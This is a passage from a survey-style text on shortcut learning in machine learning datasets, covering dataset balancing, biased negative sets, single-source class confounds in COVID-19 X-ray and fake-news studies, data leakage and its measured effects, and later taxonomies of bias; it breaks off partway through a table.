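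They also studied a remedy in which people make small edits to existing examples and label the results. Under strong assumptions, this removes single-word artifacts from the edited examples if the edits change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the label at a median rate of 43%, and almost all the artifacts disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Words that the editors did not change had become clues to the opposite label.

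Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply, in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, that balancing single words is not enough. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner's requirement. But a model could memorise the word pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing the pairs as well, and they are the only thing a model can learn from in this set. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would remove everything that could predict the label.

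Schwartz and Stanovsky think much of the information that balancing is meant to remove is worth keeping. People expect someone who receives a gift to be happy, and they need such default assumptions because most texts leave a lot unsaid. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather teach models when a default fails, by including more negation, sarcasm and metaphor in the data. They would also let models decline to answer when the context is insufficient. For social stereotypes, however, they consider balancing desirable even though it can't remove everything.

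The argument about longer combinations shows that balancing has a limit, but Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing single words can still improve generalisation. Their stronger evidence is the history of filtered benchmarks. HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, excludes examples that a model could easily solve. Early models scored 47% on it and later ones 93%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* cites a score of up to 70% on HellaSwag without the question. Filtering against one model evidently left clues that stronger models could use.

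Treating test sets and training sets separately resolves much of the disagreement. A test of understanding shouldn't be solvable by counting words, so balancing words across labels in test sets is worthwhile even if subtler clues remain. For training, it matters more whether a correlation will hold where the model is used. "Amazing" will probably keep appearing mostly in good reviews, but outside SNLI, the word "cat" doesn't indicate that a sentence contradicts a caption.

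## Negative examples and classes drawn from different sources

A classifier learns what separates a category from its negative set, so the same pictures of boats can lead to different rules when the negatives differ. In Torralba and Efros's boat example, "contains water" is a perfect rule if every boat is on water and no negative shows water, and adding more boats on water doesn't change that. Suppose instead that there are 100 pictures of boats on water and 1,000 negatives, 300 of which show empty lakes and seas. Only a quarter of the pictures with water then contain a boat, and a model that relies on water misclassifies those 300 negatives. The absence of water would still rule out a boat unless the dataset also included boats on trailers or in dry dock.

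Torralba and Efros asked whether a dataset's negatives represent the rest of the world and whether there are enough of them to make a classifier pick out the object itself. They tested only the first question, because testing the second would require a huge, unbiased collection of labelled negatives.

### The 2011 negative-set experiment

For each of their six datasets, Torralba and Efros trained one detector for cars and one for people, using 100 positives and 1,000 negatives from that dataset. They tested each detector twice on positives from its own dataset. The negatives came from the same dataset in the first test and from all six datasets in the second. Both tests had 2,000 negatives per positive, so random guessing would score the same on each. The table gives average precision in per cent.

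| Dataset | Cars, own negatives | Cars, pooled negatives | Change | People, own negatives | People, pooled negatives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | -20% | 67.4 | 52.2 | -22% |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | -18% | 68.6 | 58.0 | -15% |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | -16% | 53.8 | 42.6 | -21% |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | +8% | 60.4 | 63.4 | +5% |
| Caltech101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 0% |
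| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | -6% | 76.7 | 71.5 | -7% |
| Mean | 70.0 | 64.1 | -8% | 71.1 | 64.6 | -9% |

Torralba and Efros took the drops for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL to mean that the detectors confused some of the new negatives with positives. They thought ImageNet did well because its own negatives were so varied. They considered Caltech101 too easy. Its detector found nearly every Caltech101 car whatever the negatives were, yet the cross-dataset tests showed that it was poor at finding cars in other datasets. A dataset can therefore pass the test with new negatives because its positives are too uniform.

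Only the negatives change between the two tests, so this comparison is better controlled than the cross-dataset one. But a lower score could mean either that the training negatives were too narrow or just that other datasets contain harder negatives. Retraining the detectors with pooled negatives would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The effect is also fairly small. Pooling the negatives lowered the mean for cars from 70.0 to 64.1. In the cross-dataset test, which changed the positives as well, the mean fell from 72.4 to 44.8. Most of the loss in 2011 therefore seems to have come from the positives, although Tommasi and colleagues later found that negative bias persisted with neural features.

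### Mining hard negatives

Besides borrowing negatives from other datasets, Torralba and Efros suggested mining hard negatives, which are examples a model easily mistakes for positives. For instance, a boat detector that relies on water will report boats on empty lakes, and these pictures become negatives after people remove any that do contain boats.

This biases the dataset against the detectors used for mining. A detector that relies on water would do badly on the dataset, while one with a different weakness might do well because nobody had searched for the pictures it misclassifies.

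In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of bias in language tests. For each of 18 models, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's features and removed the test examples that these classifiers usually got right. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none exceeded 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model. Models did especially badly when the filter used the same pretrained model, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. Filtering also tended to keep examples whose labels people disagreed about. Removing easy examples differs from mining new ones, but the researchers saw similar signs of bias in two datasets whose writers had tried to fool a particular model.

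Mining hard negatives also does harm if nobody removes the positives it picks up. Developers often train search systems on queries for which a person has marked one or two relevant passages, and treat similar unmarked passages as hard negatives. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two language models check these negatives. In MS MARCO, the largest of their datasets, more than half of the queries had at least one "negative" that answered the query.

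They then retrained a search model on corrected data and scored its ranking of the first ten results on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average over 16 test collections was 0.504 with the original labels, 0.502 after they deleted the false negatives and 0.518 after they relabelled them as positives. A smaller model improved with either correction, but more with relabelling.

### A different source for each class

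In the boat example, the missing negatives make one cue misleading. The problem is more extreme when all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another. Any trace of the source then predicts the label, as the file format did when real photographs were JPEGs and generated images were PNGs.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a widely used fake-news corpus of 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it, although judging whether a story is true usually requires evidence from outside the text.

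One probe classified articles as genuine or fake using only the metadata field for their subject. It achieved an F1 score of 1.000 because genuine articles have one of two values in this field and fake ones have one of six others. A model that reads only the text can't use this field, so the result is better evidence of how the corpus was assembled than of what such models rely on.

In another probe, a simple word-based classifier trained on only 543 articles, 2% of the training set, reached an F1 of 0.933, compared with 0.981 for the full set. This suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because some legitimate tasks are also easy to learn. The words the classifier relied on are stronger evidence. "Said" and weekday names indicated genuine news, while "video", "featured image" and "getty" indicated fake news. These are signs of a publisher's house style, and they are hard to remove. Deleting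 the agency's name and duplicate articles lowered F1 by only 0.012, and F1 was still 0.926 after the 1,000 most informative words were also deleted.

Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others. The F1 of the best simple classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but much of this was because fake articles made up only 12% of the new test set, down from 46%. With the original proportion restored, F1 was 0.943. Average precision also depends on this proportion, although Verma cites its fall from 0.9995 to 0.9475 as a loss unaffected by it. AUC doesn't depend on the proportion, and it fell only to 0.987. A source shortcut would be expected to produce a small loss here, because all the genuine articles still came from Reuters.

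DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, did better than the simple classifiers on a random test set, with an F1 of 0.999. On the new subjects, it labelled almost everything fake and its F1 fell to 0.259. Its score on validation data from the training subjects was 0.9995, so the usual check before deployment would not have detected the drop.

A test on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, changed the sources too. All three models tested had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57 and were less accurate than labelling every statement real. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the articles, so length may explain some of the failure. Even so, near-perfect scores on the original corpus evidently do little to show that a model can recognise false claims.

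Using many publishers for each class doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) examines a corpus that labels every article according to its website's reputation. A language model classified 96.9% of held-out articles correctly. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the websites, so that the labels no longer reflected reliability, the model still scored 95.0%, which it could do only by recognising websites. This shows that the model could memorise websites, but not that it had done so with the real labels. The better evidence for that is that its accuracy fell to an average of 80.4% on websites absent from the training data, ranging from below 60% to above 90% depending on which websites the researchers held out.

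### COVID-19 X-rays

The same problem affected early attempts to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many researchers in 2020 took their COVID-19 images from one public repository and their other images from older datasets. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the source dataset. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of datasets.

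Maguolo and Nanni next trained networks on the masked images to separate COVID-19 from two of the three older datasets, and used the remaining dataset for the test negatives. With the lungs hidden, the AUC should have been about 0.5. It was 0.68 and 0.62 when two of the datasets supplied the test negatives, but 0.36 when the negatives were children's X-rays. In that test, the network tended to rank the children as more likely to have COVID-19 than the actual patients. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that this happened because the children's images looked so unlike the two datasets that supplied the training negatives.

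In the best-known study of the problem, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as the published systems. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked, the networks' performance stayed high on held-out images from the same data, but their accuracy halved on images from other hospitals. Maps of the image regions that influenced the networks often highlighted markers for the patient's left or right side and the corners of the image.

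Such maps can be hard to interpret, so the researchers also altered the images. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they swapped the written markers between positive and negative X-rays and found that the networks' performance depended on the markers.

The team called the underlying problem "worst-case confounding". By Hernán and colleagues' definitions, it is closer to selection, because the dataset's builders created the association through their choice of images from each source. Janizek said that methods for reducing weaker associations don't work when source and diagnosis match perfectly.

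In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues tested whether drawing the two classes from more similar sources would help a network generalize. They cropped all the images to the lungs. When the COVID-19 cases came from a German hospital and the other pneumonia cases from the NIH, the network had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. When both classes came from one regional health system in Spain and had been processed by the same team, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

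The two networks were tested on different outside sources, so the improvement from 0.38 to 0.63 is only suggestive. The Spanish images still came from two collections, and the pneumonia cases predated the pandemic, so any change at the hospitals in the meantime could have revealed the diagnosis.

### Why both classes should come from each source

More data can't correct a shortcut that is right for every example. The table below uses invented numbers for two hospitals, and its last column gives the accuracy of predicting the diagnosis from the hospital alone.

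| COVID-19, hospital A | Healthy, hospital A | COVID-19, hospital B | Healthy, hospital B | Accuracy from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

With ten times as much data from the same sources, the hospital still predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so training doesn't favour signs of disease over the hospital. If 200 images of the missing combinations are added, a model that relies on the hospital makes errors that training can correct, and with equal numbers of each combination the hospital is useless as a cue. Verma makes the same argument about a fake news corpus in which no publisher has both true and false articles. Its labels can't be used to tell whether a model recognises truth or publishers, and a larger model may just recognise the publishers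 better.

New sources don't help either if each supplies only one class. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried to improve their first network by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from Stanford. Its accuracy on those two sources rose, but it could have just learned to recognise two more sources. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether it still relied on shortcuts.

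Hiding the source is also difficult. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network identified almost perfectly which of four public datasets an X-ray came from. *When More is Less* reports that an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of the image was enough to tell two of these datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

DeGrave and Janizek therefore recommend that every institution in a study collect both positive and negative cases. They found that changing the data had a large effect on performance, while changing the network's design had little. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers some support for careful collection, since it found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset merged from several sources, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

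The proportions matter too, since a model can still use the hospital as a cue if disease is more common there. *When More is Less* merged pairs of hospital datasets without increasing the total number of images. Worst-group accuracy was lower than with a single hospital in 51% of settings, but in only 16% when the disease rates were also equalised. Without a fixed total, balancing the merged data made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where a second hospital had helped, probably because balancing discarded images.

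For news, collecting both classes from each source means checking individual articles, because a label for a whole website applies equally to its true and false stories. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an accurate report about a lawsuit that is labeled unreliable because it appeared in the *Daily Mail*. But article-level labels usually come from fact-checkers, who choose what to check. In one such dataset, most of the unreliable articles had sensational headlines about celebrities, and a simple classifier given only the headlines was correct about 78% of the time.

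## Leakage: information that should not have been available

When a dataset merges several sources, even a patient's ID number can predict disease. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe how they won a 2008 contest to detect breast cancer from mammograms. The training data covered 1,712 patients. Of those with IDs below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with 1% of those with IDs between 100,000 and 500,000 and 1.7% of those with IDs above 4,000,000. In this last group, all 18 patients with cancer had IDs between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000, a range that contained only three healthy patients. The pattern also held in the test data, so the team added it to their model as a feature. It probably arose because the organisers had combined several sources without fully hiding where each patient came from.

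Leakage is the use, in building or testing a model, of information that would not legitimately be available when the model makes real predictions. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), the standard account, distinguishes illegitimate features from illegitimate training examples. In a table with one row per patient, an illegitimate feature is a column the model shouldn't use, such as the patient ID, and an illegitimate training example is a row it shouldn't learn from, such as a copy of a patient in the test set.

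Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the task. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts illness from days off work, when people miss work because they are already ill. Similarly, a chest tube is a leaked feature if a model is supposed to diagnose collapsed lungs before treatment. A feature can be legitimate without causing the outcome, as long as it is available and still useful when the model makes its prediction.

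### Eight types in published research

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews of leakage in scientific papers and sorts the errors into eight types. The table gives an example of each type and the obvious repair.

| Type | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Testing a model on its own training examples | Hold some examples back |
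| Preprocessing on all the data | Duplicating rare cases before the split, so that copies end up on both sides | Split first, then preprocess |
| Feature selection on all the data | Keeping the features that best match the labels, including the test labels | Select features on the training set only |
| Duplicates | The same record in the training and test sets | Remove the copies |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs | Remove the features |
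| Temporal leakage | Training on records from after the test period | Train on earlier records and test on later ones |
| Dependence between training and test examples | Images of one patient in both sets, when the claim is about new patients | Keep each patient on one side of the split |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | Test on the population that the claim is about |

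Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide illegitimate features any further, because recognising them takes knowledge of the field. For example, a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs is an illegitimate feature for predicting high blood pressure. If doctors already know about the drugs, the prediction is trivial, and if they don't, the model won't have this information for a new patient.

Their definition of leakage is broader than the one from 2012. It covers any spurious relationship between features and outcome that results from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They include sampling bias, and count the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues as a case of it. They acknowledge that earlier work didn't treat sampling bias as leakage, but argue that, like the other types, it creates a spurious correlation that inflates the score. Sampling bias doesn't always work that way,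 though. Leaving out borderline cases of autism inflates the score by making the test easier, without giving the model any new cue.

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 in 30 fields. Almost a quarter of these come from a single review of attempts to predict court decisions, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers, so the total depends heavily on which fields have been reviewed. Kapoor and Narayanan regard it as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but didn't check the code. An affected paper's conclusions may still be right, but its evidence is weaker than it appeared.

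Kapoor and Narayanan also examined four papers on predicting civil wars that compared complex models with logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with incorrectly filled values, and the fourth had used features that were proxies for civil war. With these errors corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about leakage when they publish a result.

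### Learning a shortcut or inflating a score

These types differ in whether they affect what the model learns or mainly how well it seems to perform. Suppose a model is right about 80% of new cases, but a fifth of its test set consists of training examples that it has memorised. Its test accuracy will be

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 80\% = 84\%.$$

Removing the copies from the test set lowers the score to 80% but does not change the model. Choosing among models by their test scores also inflates the winner's score, although the winner may be a good choice. In both cases, the remedy is a better split or selection procedure.

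A leaked feature is a shortcut, because the model learns a cue that will be missing or misleading when it is used. The cancer model could rely on ID numbers instead of the mammograms, and would then fail at a hospital that numbers its patients differently. As with other shortcuts, a new random split wouldn't help, so someone has to remove the feature and retrain the model.

A score inflated by duplicates or by tuning on the test set should fall on fresh data collected in the same way, but a score that depends on a leaked feature should stay high, so fresh data can help tell the two problems apart. Exposing the leaked feature requires data from the setting where people will use the model. Kapoor and Narayanan note that engineers are often advised to try a model on a small scale first, but this isn't much use to researchers who want to make a scientific claim and have no product to deploy.

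Deleting a leaked column may not remove the information it contained. In 2008, Rosset and colleagues won a second contest, to identify patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organisers had deleted the diagnosis codes that gave the answer, but a missing code combined with another feature still identified many patients as certain positives or negatives. This leak alone gave an AUC of about 0.84, slightly above the second-placed team's 0.83. The winning model reached 0.88, even without the feature the winners had built from the leak. They concluded that their software for constructing features had probably captured the leak anyway.

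Some leakage both inflates the test score and lets the model learn a shortcut. If images of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising the patient. Splitting by patient prevents this inflation, much as testing on questions by new writers did for OpenBookQA. But the network may still have learned to recognise its training patients, so changing the split doesn't necessarily improve the model.

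### How much different procedures add

Two studies from 2026 measured how much particular mistakes inflate a score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets with two possible labels and a median of about 1,900 rows. Most of the experiments used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and, for each part, trains a model on the other four and tests it on that part. Roth groups the mistakes into four classes.

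| Class | Leaky procedure | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Scaling the features, or similar processing, using all the data | Almost none |
| Selection | Keeping the best of 10 model configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Selection | Reporting the best of 10 random seeds, which set the chance elements of training | +0.045 |
| Memorisation | Adding copies of test rows to the training data, at a rate of 10% | About +0.013 to +0.026 in flexible models |
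| Boundary | Splitting data at random when they have a time order | +0.023 on 14 datasets |

None of the nine estimation procedures that Roth lists raised AUC by as much as 0.005, even though textbooks warn against scaling before the split. The largest change was a drop of 0.007, when the leaky version applied scaling, encoding and another transformation in sequence.

The gain from choosing by test score is harder to interpret. Roth compared the best of 10 configurations with one picked at random, so some of the gain could come from choosing a better model. In a related experiment with 100,000 rows, where chance has little effect on scores, choosing by test score still added 0.035. Roth attributes most of this to real differences between algorithms.

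Roth estimates that chance accounts for about 90% of the gain at typical dataset sizes. This assumes that differences between random seeds are due only to chance, but the seed results are a little odd. The seed effect fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, whereas it would have fallen only to about 0.037 if it shrank with the square root of the number of rows, as Roth expects. The larger size was tested on fewer datasets, which might explain part of the difference. In another experiment, the gain from 10 seeds was only 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed.

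Duplicates helped flexible models most. Roth divided each model's average gain by the standard deviation of its gains across datasets. At 10% duplication, the result was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a simple method that can't easily memorise individual examples, and 1.11 for decision trees, which can fit every training example exactly.

Time-related leakage doesn't show up under random splits, because every training set contains records from after some of the test records. To detect it, Roth compared random splits with training on earlier rows and testing on later ones, keeping the training sets the same size. Random splits gave higher scores on only 8 of the 14 datasets with real timestamps. The largest gain was 0.12, on a 20,000-row sample of credit-card fraud data, but the gain was only 0.013 on the full dataset. On 92 currency datasets, where Roth expected no usable pattern over time, the average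 difference was -0.006.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 paired comparisons across eight datasets, three kinds of model, five random splits and five leaky procedures. The changes below are in points of AUC, where one point is 0.01.

| Procedure | What the leaky version did | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | Replaced each category with the average label of its members, including those in the test set | +2.42 |
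| Feature selection | Used all the labels to choose the 25 most predictive features | +1.93 |
| Duplicates | Copied 20% of the test examples, with their labels, into the training set | +1.52 |
| Scaling | Used the mean and spread of all the data | -0.01 |
| Imputation | Filled gaps with the median of all the data | -0.11 |

The three procedures that increased the score used test labels, while the other two used only test inputs. The ranking of target encoding above feature selection is less certain because it depends on one dataset, about extramarital affairs, where target encoding added 9.79 points. Without that dataset, target encoding's average would be 1.36 points, below the 2.15 for feature selection.

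Where the two studies overlap, they mostly agree. Roth found that target encoding added 0.021, or 2.1 points. Leaky feature selection added only 0.001 when there were fewer features than rows, but 0.018 when there was more than one feature for every ten rows. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset to give feature selection a chance to go wrong, so a result near Roth's higher figure makes sense.

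Target encoding is interesting because it can also teach a shortcut. Sharma added a meaningless category to each dataset, with about five members per value. Suppose half of all labels are positive, written as 1, and the others are 0. If a row's own label counts towards its category's average, the expected average for a positive row is

$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.5}{5} = 0.6,$$

and for a negative row it is 0.4. The category now seems to predict the label, and a model trained on these averages learns to rely on it. But a new row's label hasn't contributed to any average, so its expected value is 0.5 whatever the label is. In general, the gap between positive and negative rows is one divided by the number of members. Sharma's results follow the same pattern, with logistic regression gaining 5.87 points when categories had about two members and 0.61 when they had about fifty. The remedy is to leave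 out each training row's own label and to calculate the averages for test rows from training labels only.

Leakage that only inflates scores can still lead people to choose the wrong model. Sharma found that duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression. If logistic regression were really one point better, the duplicates would make it look worse. Leakage also made complex models look superior in the civil war research.

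Those papers also give reason to doubt that all imputation is harmless. Sharma removed values at random and filled the gaps with medians. More elaborate methods can carry much more information between rows. Sharma makes a similar point, citing theoretical work in which preprocessing that didn't use labels biased validation scores.

Both studies cover only tabular data with binary labels, and the researchers introduced most of the leakage themselves. Roth's datasets are mostly academic benchmarks, and several of Sharma's are so easy that a model without leakage already had an AUC above 0.98, which leaves little room for leakage to inflate the score. Neither study tested features that reveal the outcome, such as a drug prescribed for the disease, so their rankings can't be used to compare the seriousness of such features with that of duplicates or tuning on the test set.

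### Predicting tribunal decisions from the judgments

Predicting court decisions provides an example of leaked features. A useful prediction has to come before the decision, but researchers rarely have access to the claim forms and other documents available then. They usually train models on published judgments, whose authors already knew the outcome.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied leakage in 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The models had to predict whether each claim won, lost or ended in some other way. They received a few words describing the claim and a short summary of the facts that a language model had written from the judgment. The instructions for writing the summaries were designed to keep the outcome out, but experts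 marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%) as containing language that revealed it.

All the models but one did better on these claims than on the others. The exception was a model that used single words, perhaps because revealing a result often takes several words. But claims with revealing language could be easier for other reasons, so the researchers changed the text as well.

The main classifier used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of these, such as "claimant failed to", as revealing the outcome. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

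| What the classifier or experts could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, but no flagged phrases in testing | 60.85 |
| No flagged phrases in training or testing | 61.62 |
| Legal experts with the same descriptions and summaries | About 51 |

A classifier using only the flagged phrases beat the experts, though the comparison is uneven because the classifier had learned from 32,030 labelled claims. This doesn't mean the full model depended on those phrases, since removing them from the test set lowered its score by only 1.42 points, and retraining without them recovered about half of that. With 1,128 test claims, differences this small could be due to chance.

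Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leakage, because the retrained model still found useful information. But some of that information may also be leakage. Removing "claimant failed to" leaves overlapping phrases such as "failed to show", and the judge's choice of which facts to report may also hint at the result.

Some of the 200 phrases may also not have been leaks. One was "unauthorised deduction from", part of the ordinary name of a claim about unpaid wages, and a claimant would know this before the hearing. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model's labels matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. A model trained only on the flagged phrases may therefore have used some legitimate information.

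Documents written before the decision would avoid these problems. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights in which models did worse with such documents than with the judgments. Leakage probably explains part of the difference, but the earlier documents may also have lacked legitimate information that the court received later.

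## Later classification schemes compared

The four types that Torralba and Efros named in 2011 don't cover the leaked phrases in the tribunal judgments or hypotheses that reveal their own labels. Later schemes cover more kinds of bias and sort them by where a correlation originates, the stage of work at which it enters, or its causal mechanism. One scheme instead sorts the reasons researchers give for calling a correlation spurious.

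### Origin in the world or in the sampling

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the survey by Steinmann and colleagues, distinguishes the distribution people would observe in the world from the distorted version that a dataset samples. A spurious correlation is world-induced if it exists in the first distribution, as when waterbirds spend more time on water. It is sampling-induced if it arises only from the distortion, as when a photographer's signature appears on every waterbird picture and no others.

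Sampling-induced correlations can be accidental or deliberate. An attacker might add a few images with a small coloured patch and a false label, so that the trained model gives that label to any image with the patch. Developers also plant correlations for harmless reasons, such as marking a model as their own or building a test dataset.

Waterbirds belongs in both categories of the scheme because the link between bird and habitat is natural, but Sagawa and colleagues deliberately set it at 95%. A random sample of real photographs would replace the 95% with the natural figure, and the link would remain. The distinction between correlations that exist in the world and those created by sampling therefore predicts whether better sampling can remove a correlation. Steinmann and colleagues make little use of this distinction when they classify remedies. They group them by whether they change the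 dataset, the model or the way people use it, whatever the origin of the shortcut.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) expands the survey whose definition of spurious correlation Steinmann and colleagues criticised. In the 2024 version, Ye and colleagues wrote that spurious correlations often stem from "selection biases", in which they included datasets too small to rule out a simple but wrong rule, groups of unequal size, and sampling noise.

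Sampling noise is an odd member of this list because it isn't a bias in the usual statistical sense. Suppose a cue is unrelated to the label, and each is present half the time. The cue has about a 2% chance of matching the label in at least 15 of 20 pictures. With 100 independent cues, the chance that at least one does so is about 88%. In 2,000 pictures, a match rate of 75% or higher is practically impossible. More data from the same source therefore fixes sampling noise, but it doesn't help when each hospital supplies only one diagnosis.

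Ye and colleagues also sort remedies by whether they act on the data, on the model's internal features or after training. However, they list group distributionally robust optimisation as a post-hoc method, even though it changes the training objective to minimise the loss on the worst group.

### The stage at which bias enters

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) opens with a hypothetical example of two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses more smiles in women than in men, and fixes this by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague finds that a hiring model rates women as less suitable than men, but collecting more examples of women doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new labels reflect the same judgments.

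They list six sources of harm, in roughly the order in which they enter a project.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world itself conflicts with the designers' aims | In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, and image search could reproduce this |
| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some kind | About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and 1% from China |
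| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for what matters | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | A disease progresses differently in men and women |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure of success is unsuitable | A benchmark leaves out many of the people who will use the system |
| Deployment bias | People use the output in an unexpected way | A judge misreads a risk score |

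These are sources of harm rather than of shortcuts. If a group makes up 5% of both the population and a dataset, the model may still do worse on that group for lack of examples, even if it doesn't rely on a shortcut cue. Suresh and Guttag count this as representation bias. Deployment bias can occur even when a model has learned exactly what its designers wanted.

Two surveys, one on images and one on text, use similar divisions. *A Survey on Bias in Visual Datasets* (Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes selection, framing and label bias. Framing bias is close to capture bias, but it also covers what a picture's composition conveys about its subject. *Five Sources of Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) lists five sources: the choice of data, the annotation, the numerical representation of the text, the model and the research design. Both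 schemes separate label problems from the choice of data, and neither has a separate type for negative sets.

### Causal mechanisms

Castro and colleagues first ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. When a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, the image causes the label, because altering the scan would alter the outline. A biopsy result wouldn't change if somebody edited the photograph of the lesion. Here the label is treated as the cause, because the biopsy result stands in for the disease, which causes the lesion's appearance.

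"Causality matters in medical imaging" (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) classifies differences between the training data and the data a model is later used on. It separates a patient's anatomy from the image of it, so that a change in the patients is not confused with a change of scanner.

| Shift | What changes | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients' anatomy, for instance because they are older | Often none; otherwise reweight the images |
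| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Reweight by label or adjust the predicted probabilities |
| Acquisition | How a scanner records the same anatomy | Align and normalise the images, or learn features that don't depend on the scanner |
| Annotation | How people label the same image | Recalibrate the labels or label again |
| Manifestation | How the same disease affects the anatomy | None without strong assumptions |

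Several types of shift can occur together. In one example, there is an acquisition shift because the training scans come from a powerful research scanner while the hospital has a weaker one, and a population shift because the training patients are mostly older while the hospital's patients are of all ages.

Jones and colleagues use a similar approach for differences between groups within one dataset. Jones and Glocker give the underlying definition. Split the image into $x_Z$, the features the disease causes, and $x_A$, the features that reveal a patient's group. The data are unbiased if

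$$P(y \mid x_Z) = P(y \mid x_Z, x_A),$$

so that knowing the group adds nothing once the signs of disease are known. This can fail in three ways. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in each group. In an annotation disparity, the groups' labels follow different standards.

An invented chest X-ray example shows how alike these can look. Two hospitals X-ray 1,000 patients each. At hospital A, 200 patients have pneumonia, and a lung shadow appears in 180 of them and in 80 of the other 800. The table compares hospital A with three versions of hospital B, counting only patients with a shadow.

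| Hospital | What is different | Shadow, pneumonia recorded | Shadow, no pneumonia recorded | Share with pneumonia recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| B, prevalence disparity | Only 100 patients have pneumonia | 90 | 90 | 50% |
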